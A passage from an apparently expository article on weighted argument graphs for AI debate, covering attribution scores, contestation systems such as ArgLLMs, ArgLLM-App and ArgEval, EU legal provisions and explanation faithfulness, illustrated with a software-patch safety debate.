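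φ(r) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ σ(a with S and r) − σ(a with S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of attacks and supports that does not contain r, and n is the total number of attacks and supports. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before r in a random ordering.

The third measure, the gradient, needs edge weights. Setting the weight w(r) of an attack to 0 has the same effect as removing the attack. The gradient is the rate at which the claim's strength changes as the weight changes:

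G(r) = ∂σ(a) / ∂w(r)

In the patch debate, a's strength changes linearly as any one weight moves from 0 to 1, so when all weights are 1, each attack's gradient equals its removal score.

| Attack | Removal and gradient | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| g→f | 0.424 | 0.196 |
| h→b | 0.123 | 0.103 |
| c→b | 0.063 | 0.065 |
| e→d | 0.048 | 0.020 |
| d→c | −0.012 | −0.017 |
| b→a | −0.031 | −0.214 |
| f→a | −0.106 | −0.296 |
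| Total | 0.51 | −0.143 |

The two measures differ most, proportionally, on b→a, whose Shapley value is about seven times its removal score. The removal score is close to zero because c and h have already weakened b. The Shapley value also counts the orders in which b→a arrives before those replies, when it lowers a's strength much more. So the Shapley values reflect how serious the objection was and how much of a's strength each reply restored, while the removal score gives the effect of dropping one attack from the finished debate. A reviewer deciding what to check next needs the removal score. Someone summarising the debate for a colleague might prefer the Shapley values, which add up to the change from a's base score to its final strength, 0.557 − 0.7 = −0.143.

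The older, narrower version, by Amgoud and colleagues, divides an argument's loss of strength among its direct attackers as they stand at the end of the debate. The claim lost 0.143, of which 0.109 is attributed to f and 0.034 to b. This is probably the easiest of these results to explain, because it shows what still counts against the patch, but it leaves out the defenders' contribution.

### Properties that separate the measures

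In *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, Kampik, Potyka and colleagues (2024) compared these measures in graphs without loops, scoring arguments instead of attacks. They tested each measure against a list of principles under five gradual semantics. Three of the principles distinguish the measures under all five.

| Principle | Removal | Shapley | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
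| The scores add up to the claim's change from its base score | No | Yes | No |
| The sign matches the effect of removing the argument (counterfactuality) | Yes | No | No |
| The sign matches the effect of a small change in the argument's base score (local faithfulness) | No | No | Yes |

A "no" means that a measure can violate the principle in some graph, although it may satisfy it in many others.

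No measure can always satisfy the last two principles together. Kampik and colleagues prove this with a small graph, and the debate about holding a conference online gives another example if its last argument, L, is left out. The claim V is that the conference should be online. P objects to V, Y answers P, and F, the point about flying, attacks both P and Y. If F has a base score of 0.5 and the others have 0.8, V has a strength of 0.608 under DF-QuAD. Without F it would be 0.672, so F seems to harm V. But raising F's base score to 0.6 lifts V to 0.626, so F also seems to help.

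Both results are correct. F weakens the objection to V and also weakens the reply to that objection, and the balance between these effects depends on how strong F already is. A display that only coloured F green or red would mislead people, so it should also indicate whether the colour shows the effect of deleting F or of believing it slightly more.

Removal scores have another weakness when several arguments have the same effect. Amgoud and colleagues give the example of two attackers, either of which would defeat an argument alone. Removing just one changes nothing, so both score zero, although the argument has lost all its strength. The same happens to h→b and c→b if every base score in the patch debate is 1. Gradients are also zero there, whereas Shapley values divide the effect between the two attacks. Kampik and colleagues plot a milder version under the quadratic energy semantics,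 in which a claim gains more and more full-strength supporters. With ten supporters, the removal score and gradient of each are visually indistinguishable from zero, while each Shapley value is still about 0.05. LLM debaters can easily make one point in ten different ways, and a reviewer who saw ten scores near zero might wrongly conclude that the point had no influence.

Shapley values take much more computation than removal or gradients. The seven attacks in the patch debate form only 128 possible sets, but each further attack doubles that number, so exact calculation would be infeasible for a debate with 100 attacks. Yin, Potyka and Toni therefore estimate the values by random sampling. Removal takes one recomputation per attack, and in a graph without loops, a program can compute all the gradients in a single backward pass, as in neural network training.

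### Explaining a change of verdict

Attribution scores describe one graph. Reviewers also need explanations when new evidence arrives and the outcome changes, particularly if several things changed at once. In *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*, Kampik and colleagues consider two arguments of interest whose order of strength differs before and after an update. They define three kinds of explanation, each a set of changed arguments:

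- A set is sufficient if its changes alone, without the rest of the update, would have altered the order.
- A set is counterfactual if it is sufficient and undoing its changes, while keeping all the others, would restore the old order.
- A set is necessary if every sufficient set includes at least one of its members and no smaller part of it has this property.

These definitions compare two arguments, but they can also cover a threshold if we treat it as a rival argument with a base score of 0.5 and no attackers. Suppose the debaters learn more about the patch the next day. The commit message about the removed thread turns out to be ambiguous, so h falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The load test covered only part of the system, so g falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Someone confirms that the log behind d is old, so e rises from 0.8 to 0.9. With these three changes, the patch now fails.

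| Changes applied | Strength of a | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.557 | Passes |
| h only | 0.495 | Fails |
| g only | 0.451 | Fails |
| e only | 0.563 | Passes |
| e and g | 0.456 | Fails |
| e and h | 0.513 | Passes |
| e, g and h | 0.416 | Fails |

Both {h} and {g} are sufficient. Only {g} is counterfactual, because restoring g to 0.8 would let the patch pass again, while restoring h would not. The necessary set is {g, h}, because every combination of these changes that makes the patch fail includes g, h or both.

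The counterfactual explanation is the most useful for a team that wants the patch approved. The team should extend the load test, because clarifying the commit message wouldn't be enough. The sufficient sets would matter more in a review of what went wrong, because they show that the doubt about the thread was also serious enough to stop the patch. Kampik and colleagues prove that such explanations exist exactly when an update changes the order, and they provide an implementation. They have not evaluated the explanations in a real application because, they say, applications of weighted argument graphs are still at an early stage.

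### Explaining why one claim outranks another

Two claims can also differ within a single debate. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, score each argument by its influence on the gap between two claims. The score is the argument's influence on the first claim minus its influence on the second, measured by removal, Shapley values or gradients. Subtraction may seem an arbitrary choice, but they prove that no other way of combining the two influences satisfies three reasonable conditions:

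- Swapping the claims reverses the sign of the score.
- If the argument has no influence on the second claim, the score equals its influence on the first.
- The score for claim 1 over claim 3 equals the score for 1 over 2 plus the score for 2 over 3.

Suppose a second patch, also with a base score of 0.7, touches the same shared memory but has already passed a load test. Then b attacks both claims, but f attacks only the first. The second patch has a strength of 0.663, and the first has 0.557. Measured by removal, b contributes about −0.006 to the second patch's lead and f contributes 0.106, so almost the whole difference comes from the load test. Separate explanations of the two patches would list the shared memory as a problem for both, which doesn't help anyone choose between them.

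The best evidence for contrastive scores comes from a test on deliberately biased data. Yin and colleagues took a dataset of criminal defendants and raised the risk labels of many of the African-American defendants. They trained a small neural network on the altered data and translated the network into a weighted argument graph. For one defendant rated medium risk, race had the smallest gradient score of the eight inputs (−0.0175) when they explained that rating by itself, but the largest (0.2764) when they explained why it was medium rather than low. Across 141 similar cases, race's average rank rose from 5.16 to 2.62.

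The result is encouraging, but the researchers had chosen cases in which changing only the defendant's race moved the prediction from medium to low, so they knew which contrast to ask about. A reviewer looking for an unknown bias would have to try many contrasts. The researchers plan user studies but have not yet run any.

### Finding weights that give a desired strength

All these methods explain a strength that the semantics has already computed. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from the strength a user thinks the claim should have. Its contestability problem is to find edge weights that give the claim this strength without changing the arguments, relations or base scores.

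Suppose a reviewer thinks that removing the other thread answers b less completely than the weight of h→b implies. Lowering that weight from 1 to about 0.54 brings a down to 0.5, and any lower weight makes the patch fail. She can therefore overturn the verdict by showing that h answers b little more than half as well as the original weight implies, even if she accepts that h is true and relevant.

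Changing the weights cannot give a claim every possible strength. The claim is strongest when every support has a weight of 1 and every attack has a weight of 0. It is weakest when its direct attacks have a weight of 1, its direct supports have a weight of 0, and its attackers are as strong as possible. Yin and colleagues prove that every value between these limits is attainable. For the patch, the range is 0.028 to 0.7. Changing the weights cannot raise the claim to 0.75, because the debate contains no supports that could lift it above its base score.

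In the paper's introductory example, a recommender system gives a film a score of 0.827 and a user wants 0.3, which seems to be outside the range that changing the weights can reach. Cutting the link from the film's acting, its most influential support, lowers the score only to 0.802, and the strengths reported for the other arguments imply that no weights could lower it below about 0.78. To get 0.3, the user would have to change the film's base score or add an objection. A system that lets users challenge scores this way should therefore compute the range first and tell the user when a request is impossible.

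The method finds suitable weights using the gradients of the attacks and supports, which Yin and colleagues call gradient-based relation attribution explanations. The sign of a gradient is predictable if only one path leads from an attack to the claim. A direct attack never has a positive gradient, and each further attack on the path reverses the sign. With several paths, the sign is not guaranteed, for the same reason that F was ambiguous in the conference debate.

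The algorithm works as follows:

1. Compute the claim's current strength and stop if it is within 0.01 of the desired one.
2. Increase each weight in turn by 0.00001, recompute the claim's strength, and divide the change by 0.00001 to estimate the gradient.
3. Move every weight in the direction that brings the claim closer to the desired strength, by an amount proportional to its gradient, but keep it between 0 and 1.
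4. Return to the first step, up to 1,000 times.

The search takes larger steps when the claim is far from the target. This kind of search can get stuck, so if it fails, it starts again from different weights.

The algorithm adjusts all the weights together and changes the most influential ones most, so for the patch it would not make the reviewer's change. To reach 0.5, it would lower g→f to about 0.88 and h→b to about 0.97, with even smaller changes to c→b and e→d. Most of the reduction would fall on the load test, which the reviewer had not complained about. A practical tool would need to let her lock the weights she accepts.

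Yin and colleagues consider only graphs without loops, where a program can compute each strength once, in order, and the result changes smoothly with the weights. In a graph with loops, the strengths may never settle. Suppose f and g attack each other and both have base scores of 1. DF-QuAD starts both strengths at 1, lowers both to 0 because each has a full-strength attacker, then returns both to 1, and repeats this cycle forever. With base scores of 0.8, both strengths settle at 0.444. The researchers note that many applications have a layered structure without loops. But in AI debates, two models often contradict each other directly, so a system would have to remove such loops before using this method.

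They tested the algorithm only on randomly generated graphs, with 100 graphs per setting, and always set the target at the midpoint of the attainable range.

| | Like recommender systems | Like neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 10 to 100 arguments, with about as many relations | Up to 65 arguments and 904 relations |
| Semantics | DF-QuAD and two others | One based on neural networks |
| Success rate | 100% | 100% |
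| Most attempts needed | 4 | 2 |
| Longest average run time for any setting | Under 1.5 seconds | 12.5 seconds |
| Longest median run time for any setting | Under 0.12 seconds | 6.44 seconds |

The run times, measured on an ordinary desktop computer, are short enough for interactive use on debates of this size. The success rate is less impressive than it looks, because the midpoint is always attainable and probably easier to reach than a value near either limit. The random procedure for the first type of graph would also leave the claim with no attackers or supporters about one time in seven, leaving nothing to solve. Yin and colleagues list real applications and user studies as future work.

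### What the weights mean

An algorithm that can find weights for any attainable answer gives no reason to believe that answer. The patch debate has many solutions even for a single target. If only one weight may change, these are the values that bring a to 0.5:

| Attack | Weight needed |
|---|---|
| g→f | 0.87 |
| h→b | 0.54 |
| c→b | 0.10 |
| e→d | None (a stays at 0.509 even with a weight of 0) |

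Each weight implies a different criticism of the patch, and the algorithm has no information about which one is true. The method also works in the other direction. If the team's threshold were 0.6, someone eager to deploy could lower the weight of f→a to just under 0.6, claim that load testing matters less for this release, and get a passing verdict as formally correct as the original.

Yin and colleagues treat a base score as the prior belief in an argument and an edge weight as its relevance, which may express a user's preferences. They would therefore answer that edge weights are not meant to be true or false. This is convincing for films. If someone doesn't care about acting, nothing beyond her taste determines how much acting should count in her recommendations, and a weight that produces the rating she wants may be a reasonable guess at that taste. It is still only a guess, because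 other weights would give the same rating and might serve her badly for the next film.

It is much less convincing for the patch, because whether removing one thread eliminates the conflict over shared memory depends on the code, not on anyone's preferences. Some weights in a safety debate do involve values, such as how much an untested load condition should count when a delay would also be costly. A system should separate factual weights from value-based ones and require a reviewer who lowers a factual weight to give a reason that others can check, preferably as a new argument in the graph.

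The weights are still useful if the reviewer treats them as a sensitivity test. Rejecting the patch because of the thread alone requires believing that h→b deserves a weight below 0.54, and she can ask whether the evidence supports that. If she would put it at 0.9, her objection is real but doesn't justify a different verdict. For this purpose, finding the smallest change to the one attack she doubts is more informative than adjusting every weight at once.

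Weights would also be harder to manipulate if the same set had to give the right answer in many cases. Yin and colleagues suggest a version of this as future work, where one set of weights must produce the desired strengths under several sets of base scores. Someone who discounted load testing to approve one patch would then have to apply the same discount to earlier patches, including any that failed under load.

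## Systems that let users contest arguments and attacks

To contest a verdict, a user has to say why the system is wrong, and the system has to assess that reason and correct itself if the reason is good. By contrast, adjusting weights until a claim reaches a chosen strength can change a verdict without anyone giving a reason. Several recent systems let users challenge an argument graph and see a new verdict, but they do much less to check whether the challenge is right.

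### What contestation adds to explanation

Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues point out in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) that research on explainable AI does not usually require anyone to correct a system when an explanation exposes a fault. In their account, a contestable system must be able to explain its decisions and redress its mistakes. The challenger must give grounds for the challenge, and the system and challenger must be able to interact, since an answer often prompts another question.

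In their example, a bank lends only to people in continuous employment and treats any career break as an interruption. An applicant learns that the bank refused her because of a career break. She replies that her employer encouraged the break for training, and the bank could then revise its rule to allow an exception. The same challenge can have different targets, which correspond to different challenges in the patch debate.

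| What the user contests | Bank loan | Patch debate |
|---|---|---|
| The output | The refusal, whatever the reason | The verdict that the patch is safe |
| The reasoning in this case | Counting this applicant's training as an interruption | Counting last night's load test as an answer to f |
| The model in general | The rule that any break interrupts employment | The practice of accepting any load test as an answer, for every patch |

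Someone can dispute a system's output without an explanation, but she has to see how the system works to dispute its reasoning or model. Leofante and colleagues therefore think most existing explanation methods give too little information. A list of influential features would show the applicant that her career break mattered, but not that a rule about continuous employment was the reason. A counterfactual explanation might show her what to change about herself to get a loan, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the refusal was a mistake.

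The earlier research that Leofante and colleagues survey assumes that the challenger is human, such as the person affected by the decision, a representative, a member of a group bringing a joint complaint, a subject expert or a regulator. They add that the challenger could also be another AI system, which suits AI debate. The methods proposed in the earlier research include involving affected people in the design, logging how the system operates and giving explanations. Much of this research treats contestation as a review after the decision. Leofante and colleagues want the system itself to process the challenge, and argue that argument graphs suit this because a challenge can take the same form as the reasoning it attacks. They cite existing methods for each part of the process but acknowledge that combining them into a complete system will take considerable engineering.

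European law requires parts of this, though not argument graphs. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions about a person that a system makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law permits such a decision, the person can request human intervention and challenge the outcome, as *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) explains. Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation, but not to a correction. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide that right, according to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. Prajescu and Confalonieri expected it to take effect in August 2027, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026, so it is already in force. Since this summer's amendments,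 the rules that include Article 14, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as employment and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The rules that classify systems as high-risk start on the same dates, so it is unclear how much effect Article 86 can have before then. None of these provisions would normally cover the patch, because deploying it is not a decision about a person.

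### Three objections to the same verdict

A reviewer may have very different objections to the verdict on the patch. Three of these objections would each make the grounded semantics reject a, the claim that the patch is safe.

| Objection | Example | Change to the graph |
|---|---|---|
| g is false | The load test crashed before it started | Add an argument that attacks g |
| g is true but does not answer f | The test ran on a different build | Remove the attack g→f |
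| An argument is missing | The patch changes a file format, so the team cannot undo it | Add an argument that attacks a |

The distinction between the first two can matter in a larger graph. In this graph, the reviewer could enter "the test ran on a different build" as an attack on g, and the verdict would be the same as if she removed g→f, because g attacks only f. But suppose a debater had also objected that the load-testing equipment is broken, and g answered this too, since a test on any build shows that the equipment works. If the reviewer attacks g, the objection about the equipment stands again, and the team may spend a day repairing equipment that works. If she removes only g→f, the graph correctly shows that the team needs to run the same test on the right build.

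A missing argument is the hardest to notice, because an explanation drawn from the graph cannot include it. If a user adds it to a weighted graph, it also needs a base score. With the scores used earlier, a has a strength of 0.557, above the 0.5 threshold for the patch to pass. If the objection about the file format gets a score of 0.8, a falls to 0.111 and the patch fails. If it gets 0.1, a falls only to 0.501 and the patch still passes. A system that lets the user write an argument but has an LLM score it may therefore accept the argument but give it a score too low to make much difference.

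### Argumentative LLMs

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, built one of the first systems in which an LLM produces a graph that users can contest. They call such systems argumentative LLMs, or ArgLLMs. The system decides whether a claim is true or false in four steps:

1. An LLM writes one short argument for the claim and one against it, or declines if it finds no convincing argument. At depth 1 the graph stops there. At depth 2 the LLM also writes an argument for and against each of these two, which makes seven arguments including the claim.
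2. The LLM gives each argument a base score by stating its confidence, from 0% to 100%, that the argument makes a compelling case. The claim itself gets either a neutral 0.5 or the LLM's own estimate.
3. DF-QuAD computes the claim's strength.
4. The system answers "true" if the strength is above 0.5 and "false" otherwise.

In one example, the claim is that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The supporting argument scores 0.85, the attacking argument scores 0.70, and the claim's final score is 0.75. If the claim had started at a neutral 0.5, DF-QuAD would have given 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575. The reported score therefore implies that the LLM initially rated the claim at about 0.71 and that the arguments raised it by only about 0.04.

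The scoring prompt also has the LLM give a single number for both whether an argument is true and how well it supports or refutes its target. A true but irrelevant argument and a relevant but false one could both get 0.3. If g, the load test argument, got a low score, the reviewer could not tell whether the score reflected doubt that the test took place or doubt that it answered the objection about load.

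Freedman and colleagues tested the method on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim targets common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires combining several facts, and MedClaim comes from medical examinations. In the baselines, the LLM answered directly, gave a confidence score, or reasoned step by step before answering (chain-of-thought). The table gives accuracy averaged over the seven LLMs tested on all three sets.

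| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 72% | 66% | 60% |
| Confidence score | 72% | 65% | 59% |
| Chain-of-thought | 74% | 68% | 62% |
| ArgLLM, neutral claim, depth 1 | 67% | 60% | 55% |
| ArgLLM, neutral claim, depth 2 | 67% | 61% | 56% |
| ArgLLM, estimated claim, depth 1 | 74% | 66% | 58% |
| ArgLLM, estimated claim, depth 2 | 73% | 65% | 58% |

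Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLMs perform comparably with chain-of-thought. That is fair for the versions that start from the LLM's own estimate of the claim, although they trail by about four points on MedClaim. But these versions are about as accurate as asking the LLM for a confidence score, so the arguments seem to add little accuracy. When the claim starts at 0.5, so that the verdict depends only on the arguments, accuracy drops by three to seven points at depth 1 and is not far above chance on the medical claims. GPT-4o, a larger model, did better on MedClaim, scoring 85% with either a direct answer or chain-of-thought and 83% with the best ArgLLM. All these models are now old, and current ones may write and score arguments better.

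The more accurate versions are harder to contest because they depend heavily on the claim's base score, and nothing in the graph explains where that score came from. If the LLM rates a claim at 0.9, an unanswered attack of strength 0.4 lowers it to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the system still outputs "true". A user can dispute the 0.9, but the graph contains no argument for it that she can examine. The neutral version gives her an explanation that covers the whole decision, but its decisions are less accurate.

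### What the contestability properties guarantee

A user can also argue with an ordinary LLM by typing an objection, but it may ignore her or agree too readily. Freedman and colleagues wanted a formal guarantee about the effect of a challenge. They call an argument pro if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and con if the number is odd. Supports do not count. They then define two properties of a gradual semantics:

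- Base score contestability: raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and raising the base score of a con argument never increases it.
- Argument relation contestability: adding a new pro argument, linked to one existing argument, never lowers the claim's strength, and adding a new con argument never increases it.

In both cases the rest of the graph stays the same. The same inequalities, read in reverse, cover lowering a score or removing an argument that has no attackers or supporters of its own. According to Proposition 1 of the paper, DF-QuAD has both properties.

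Each attack on the path from an argument to the claim reverses the direction of a change. The effect on the claim is therefore predictable only when the argument has a single path to it, and the point about flying in the conference debate has more than one.

ArgLLMs build trees, so each argument has only one path to the root claim. An argument that bears on two others, such as the objection that the server's clock was wrong, would have to appear twice, and a user who refutes one copy must remember to refute the other.

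The guarantee is also weaker than the paper's introduction suggests. Freedman and colleagues write there that changing the graph will have a measurable effect on the output, but Proposition 1 rules out only an effect in the wrong direction. If h, the argument that the other thread no longer exists, had a base score of 1, then b would have a strength of 0, and nothing the reviewer did to c, the argument about the lock, would affect the patch's score. Freedman and colleagues report that the quadratic energy semantics satisfies stricter versions of both properties. Even so, a challenge may change a score without moving it past the threshold.

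More importantly, neither property concerns whether the verdict is true. In the paper's demonstration, the system wrongly labelled a claim from StrategyClaim as false. The attacking argument contained a fallacy, and lowering its base score from 0.9 to 0.5 changed the verdict to the correct one, "true", but the researchers already knew the correct answer. Both properties hold equally when a user mistakes a sound attack for a fallacy, lowers its score by the same amount and changes a correct "false" to an incorrect "true".

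In the patch debate, removing g→f has the same effect whether or not the reviewer has a good reason for it. The strength of a falls from 0.557 to 0.133, as it should if the reviewer is right, both when she has compared the build numbers and found that they differ and when another reviewer has opened the wrong log.

A correct challenge can make a correct verdict wrong. Suppose the patch is safe and passed a load test last week, but no debater mentioned that test. The verdict to accept the patch instead depends on g, which cites a test last night that never took place. A reviewer who discovers this is right to reject g, but f then stands, and the system rejects a safe patch until someone adds last week's test.

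The properties are still worth having because they make the system respond predictably to challenges. Without them, a user with a valid objection could strengthen the claim she was trying to refute, with no way to predict this. Any gain in accuracy depends on whether the people who challenge the system are right more often than the LLM was and correct enough of its errors. Freedman and colleagues list human evaluation as future work.

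### Contesting a graph in ArgLLM-App

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a public web application based on this method. The user types a yes-or-no question or a claim, such as "Ukraine will join the EU before 2030", and the application displays the graph with each argument's base score and the claim's final strength. The graph can have one or two layers below the claim, with up to four attackers and four supporters for each argument. The user can choose one of three semantics before starting.

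Users can contest the result by changing an argument's base score with a slider or by using buttons to add an attacker or supporter to any argument. They can also state an objection in a chat window, and the LLM turns it into an argument and selects where to attach it. Users can upload a PDF as a trusted source for the LLM to use when it builds the graph. The application revises its answer after each change to the graph.

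The features listed in the paper do not include deleting an attack, changing an attack's weight, or linking two arguments already in the graph. Of the three objections to the patch, a user can therefore raise two directly. She can say that g is false, by lowering its score or attacking it, and she can add an argument that the debate missed. She has no direct way to say that g is true but does not answer f.

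Moving g's slider to zero is an obvious workaround, but a base score of zero does not always give an argument a strength of zero. If g's strength were zero, it would have no effect anywhere, because each argument in a tree has only one target. Suppose a debater had supported g with the argument that the test's log is on the shared drive, which has a score of 0.8. The reviewer agrees with both statements but knows that the test ran on a different build.

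| Reviewer's action | Strength of g | Strength of f | Strength of a | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.032 | 0.642 | Passes |
| Sets g to 0 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.557 | Passes |
| Sets g and its supporter to 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.133 | Fails |

Setting g to zero, the most drastic change available to g, still leaves the patch passing because DF-QuAD lets the supporting argument raise g from zero to 0.8. Both contestability properties hold here, since a moved in the expected direction. To overturn the verdict with the sliders, the reviewer would also have to give a score of zero to the existence of a log she has just read. The recorded reasons for the new verdict would then be two statements she believes to be true.

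Other designs could record her objection accurately. In the method by Yin and colleagues, setting the weight of the edge g→f to zero would cancel the attack without changing g. AF-XRAY suspends attacks in graphs without scores. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) proposes systems in which users adjust strengths, add attacks or introduce new premises, and a solver then recomputes the status of every argument. Adding a delete button to each attack in ArgLLM-App, with a box for the reason, would be a small change and would cover the most common case that its sliders handle badly.

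The chat window probably doesn't solve the problem, because the LLM can only add arguments. If the reviewer typed that the test used a different build, the LLM would probably enter this as an attack on g, or perhaps as a new attack on a, and she would have to check where it put her objection. Dejl, Gorur and Toni describe the application as a prototype, and their three-page paper reports no user study. They limit automatically generated graphs to two layers to avoid overloading users.

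### Correcting one case and correcting later ones

In ArgLLM-App, a challenge affects only the graph in front of the user. If the LLM makes the same mistake about the next patch, the reviewer has to find and correct it again. Dejl and colleagues designed ArgEval, their system for mining arguments from written guidelines, to avoid this repetition. Their test of global contestability is whether a correction prompted by one case can improve the results for others.

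Before ArgEval is given any case, an LLM reads the guidelines, lists the available options and builds one general graph for each option. It attaches a condition to every argument, stating when the argument applies. In one of the medical graphs, for example, an attacking argument applies only if the tumour involves certain critical brain structures or the patient scores below 50 on a scale of everyday functioning. For a specific patient, an LLM extracts the relevant facts from the case description, and a program checks the conditions and deletes each argument whose condition fails, along with everything below that argument in the tree. DF-QuAD then scores each option using the remaining arguments.

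The same design could handle the load test. A local correction would remove the attack g→f for this patch. A global correction would restrict the general argument that a load test has taken place, so that it attacks f only when the tested build and the released build have the same identifier. With the global correction, the reviewer would not have to repeat her objection for the next patch.

Dejl and colleagues evaluated ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They took relevant pages from four clinical guidelines and kept nine treatment options. They used an LLM to write 360 short patient descriptions, covering every combination of four ages, three results of a genetic test, five levels of everyday functioning, three tumour locations and two sexes. Rules reviewed by an oncologist labelled each treatment for each patient as recommended, maybe recommended or not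 recommended, giving 3,240 labels.

The main measure, the label match rate, is the share of treatment scores that fall in the range for their label: 0.5 to 1 for recommended, 0.25 to 0.75 for maybe and 0 to 0.5 for not recommended. The ranges overlap, so a score of 0.4 counts as correct for both "maybe" and "not recommended". Before any challenge, ArgEval's match rate depended heavily on its settings, ranging from 0.443 to 0.849 with the LLM gpt-oss-20b. The same LLM scored 0.878 when asked directly for a rating. With Qwen3-30B, the best version of ArgEval reached 0.882, compared with 0.863 for direct rating.

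For a case study of contestation, the researchers deliberately chose a version with a moderate match rate of 0.801. They examined its recommendations for one elderly patient with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. It correctly recommended a shorter course of radiotherapy, but it ranked two unsuitable treatments, a longer course and surgery, above a suitable drug. They made two kinds of change:

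- In the graph for the longer course, they slightly raised the base scores of the two attacking arguments and lowered those of the supporting ones, until the treatment's score for this patient fell just below 0.5.
- For surgery, the arguments were already right. The LLM had failed to recognise that a tumour in the thalamus met the conditions for advising against an operation, so they clarified the descriptions of two facts that it had to extract.

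| gpt-oss-20b | Label match rate | Correct labels out of 3,240 |
|---|---|---|
| ArgEval before the changes | 0.801 | About 2,595 |
| ArgEval after the changes | 0.878 | About 2,846 |
| LLM asked directly | 0.878 | About 2,843 |

Changes prompted by one patient corrected about 250 labels overall, which is strong evidence that a global correction can improve labels for cases other than the one that prompted it. However, the final result only matches that of the LLM working without a graph, since three extra labels are not a meaningful advantage. ArgEval's practical benefit is that the version in the case study generated about a tenth as much text as the LLM did when rating every patient and treatment separately.

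Several features of the test favoured large gains. A third of the invented patients had tumours in the thalamus, so one clearer description could correct up to 120 labels for surgery. Real patients vary in many more ways. The researchers made the changes with access to the correct labels and to an oncologist, and measured the effect on the same set of patients that the example came from. They did not give the LLM an equivalent correction, such as a sentence about the thalamus in its prompt, so the study does not show that the argument graph made the improvement possible. Dejl and colleagues leave user studies to future work, and it is not yet known whether a clinician could find and fix the same faults.

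The two corrections also suggest that users will need access to more than the arguments and their scores. The error about surgery came from an LLM's reading of the patient's description, before the semantics computed anything. A clinician who could change only arguments and scores might have lowered the score for surgery until this patient's result looked right, which could have made the recommendation worse for patients who should have an operation. ArgEval lets users correct the extracted facts and their descriptions as well as the graph, which seems essential for global corrections.

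### Mistaken and self-interested challenges

If a system accepts every challenge, whoever challenges last can decide the verdict. Under the grounded semantics, anyone can block the patch by adding one objection that nobody has yet answered. In the weighted version of the debate, adding three new arguments attacking a, each with a base score of only 0.05, lowers a's strength from 0.557 to 0.478, which blocks the patch. Someone eager to deploy can change the verdict just as easily, by attacking f with the argument that small patches do not need load tests, or by lowering f's base score because they find the objection tiresome.

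Neither ArgLLM-App nor ArgEval assesses a user's reason before recomputing the result, and a user can move a slider without giving a reason. Both systems fall short of the proposal by Leofante and colleagues, in which the system evaluates the grounds for a challenge and redresses only the issues that the user raises successfully. Leofante and colleagues cite earlier research on detecting malicious behaviour in debates with many participants, but do not specify how a system should decide that a challenge has succeeded.

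In an argument graph, a challenge can enter as a new argument, and other participants can attack it before the verdict changes. If an engineer argues that small patches do not need load tests, a debater could reply that a smaller patch caused last month's outage. The engineer's challenge would then fail unless he could answer that reply. ArgLLM-App supports only one user at a time, so nobody else can reply, though its designers suggest adding support for several users. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes, as a long-term research agenda, that several models with different sources and styles of reasoning deliberate together on competing hypotheses.

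A round of replies would not be enough in an AI debate, because a capable debater may give a plausible answer to a correct objection. The reviewer might know that the test used the wrong build and still lose the exchange. For factual disputes, the system should ask both sides for evidence that a person can check. Two build identifiers would settle this dispute, and the system should not let a persuasive argument override them.

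Restricting what a user can change is another safeguard. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) studies which changes to base scores would produce a desired outcome when only some arguments, called mutable arguments, may change. An honest reviewer could use this to learn how far she would have to revise one belief, but, like the search for edge weights, it is equally useful to someone trying to manipulate the verdict. Making f immutable for the engineer who wrote the patch would stop him from lowering its base score to get a pass. However, somebody has to choose which arguments each person may alter, and a poor choice could prevent a valid challenge.

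Global changes need stricter controls than local ones, because a mistake affects every later case to which the argument applies. I think a challenge should apply only to the current case by default, until a second person approves it for general use. Before approving it, that person could run the revised graphs on earlier cases with known outcomes, including some that the challenger has not seen. This takes little computation with ArgEval, because the program can recompute old cases without asking an LLM to rebuild their graphs. A proposed rule that load tests count only for the same build should pass such a check. A rule that small patches never need load tests would fail only if the collection included a small patch that had broken under load.

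## What the explanation is faithful to

To correct an argument graph, a reviewer needs to know what its explanations describe. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it states what actually produced the result. In an AI debate, debaters write arguments, an extractor (usually another LLM) turns their text into a graph, and a semantics computes the verdict. An explanation can be faithful to one of these steps but not to another.

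### The computation, the debate and the model

An explanation drawn from an argument graph could be faithful to three different things:

- It is faithful to the computation if the semantics really did reach the verdict from the arguments and attacks it names.
- It is faithful to the debate if the debaters really made those arguments and aimed them at those targets.
- It is faithful to the model if it gives the real reason why the LLM produced those arguments and scores instead of others.

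The explanation is guaranteed to be faithful only to the computation. Freedman and colleagues compare an argument graph to a decision tree, whose rules both make the decision and explain it. Quoting earlier work on interpretable models, they say that such models provide explanations "faithful to what the model actually computes". This is correct, but the "model" here is the graph together with the semantics. They begin the same paper by complaining that LLMs cannot explain their outputs in a way that reflects their own reasoning and knowledge, and computing a verdict from what an LLM wrote doesn't solve that problem.

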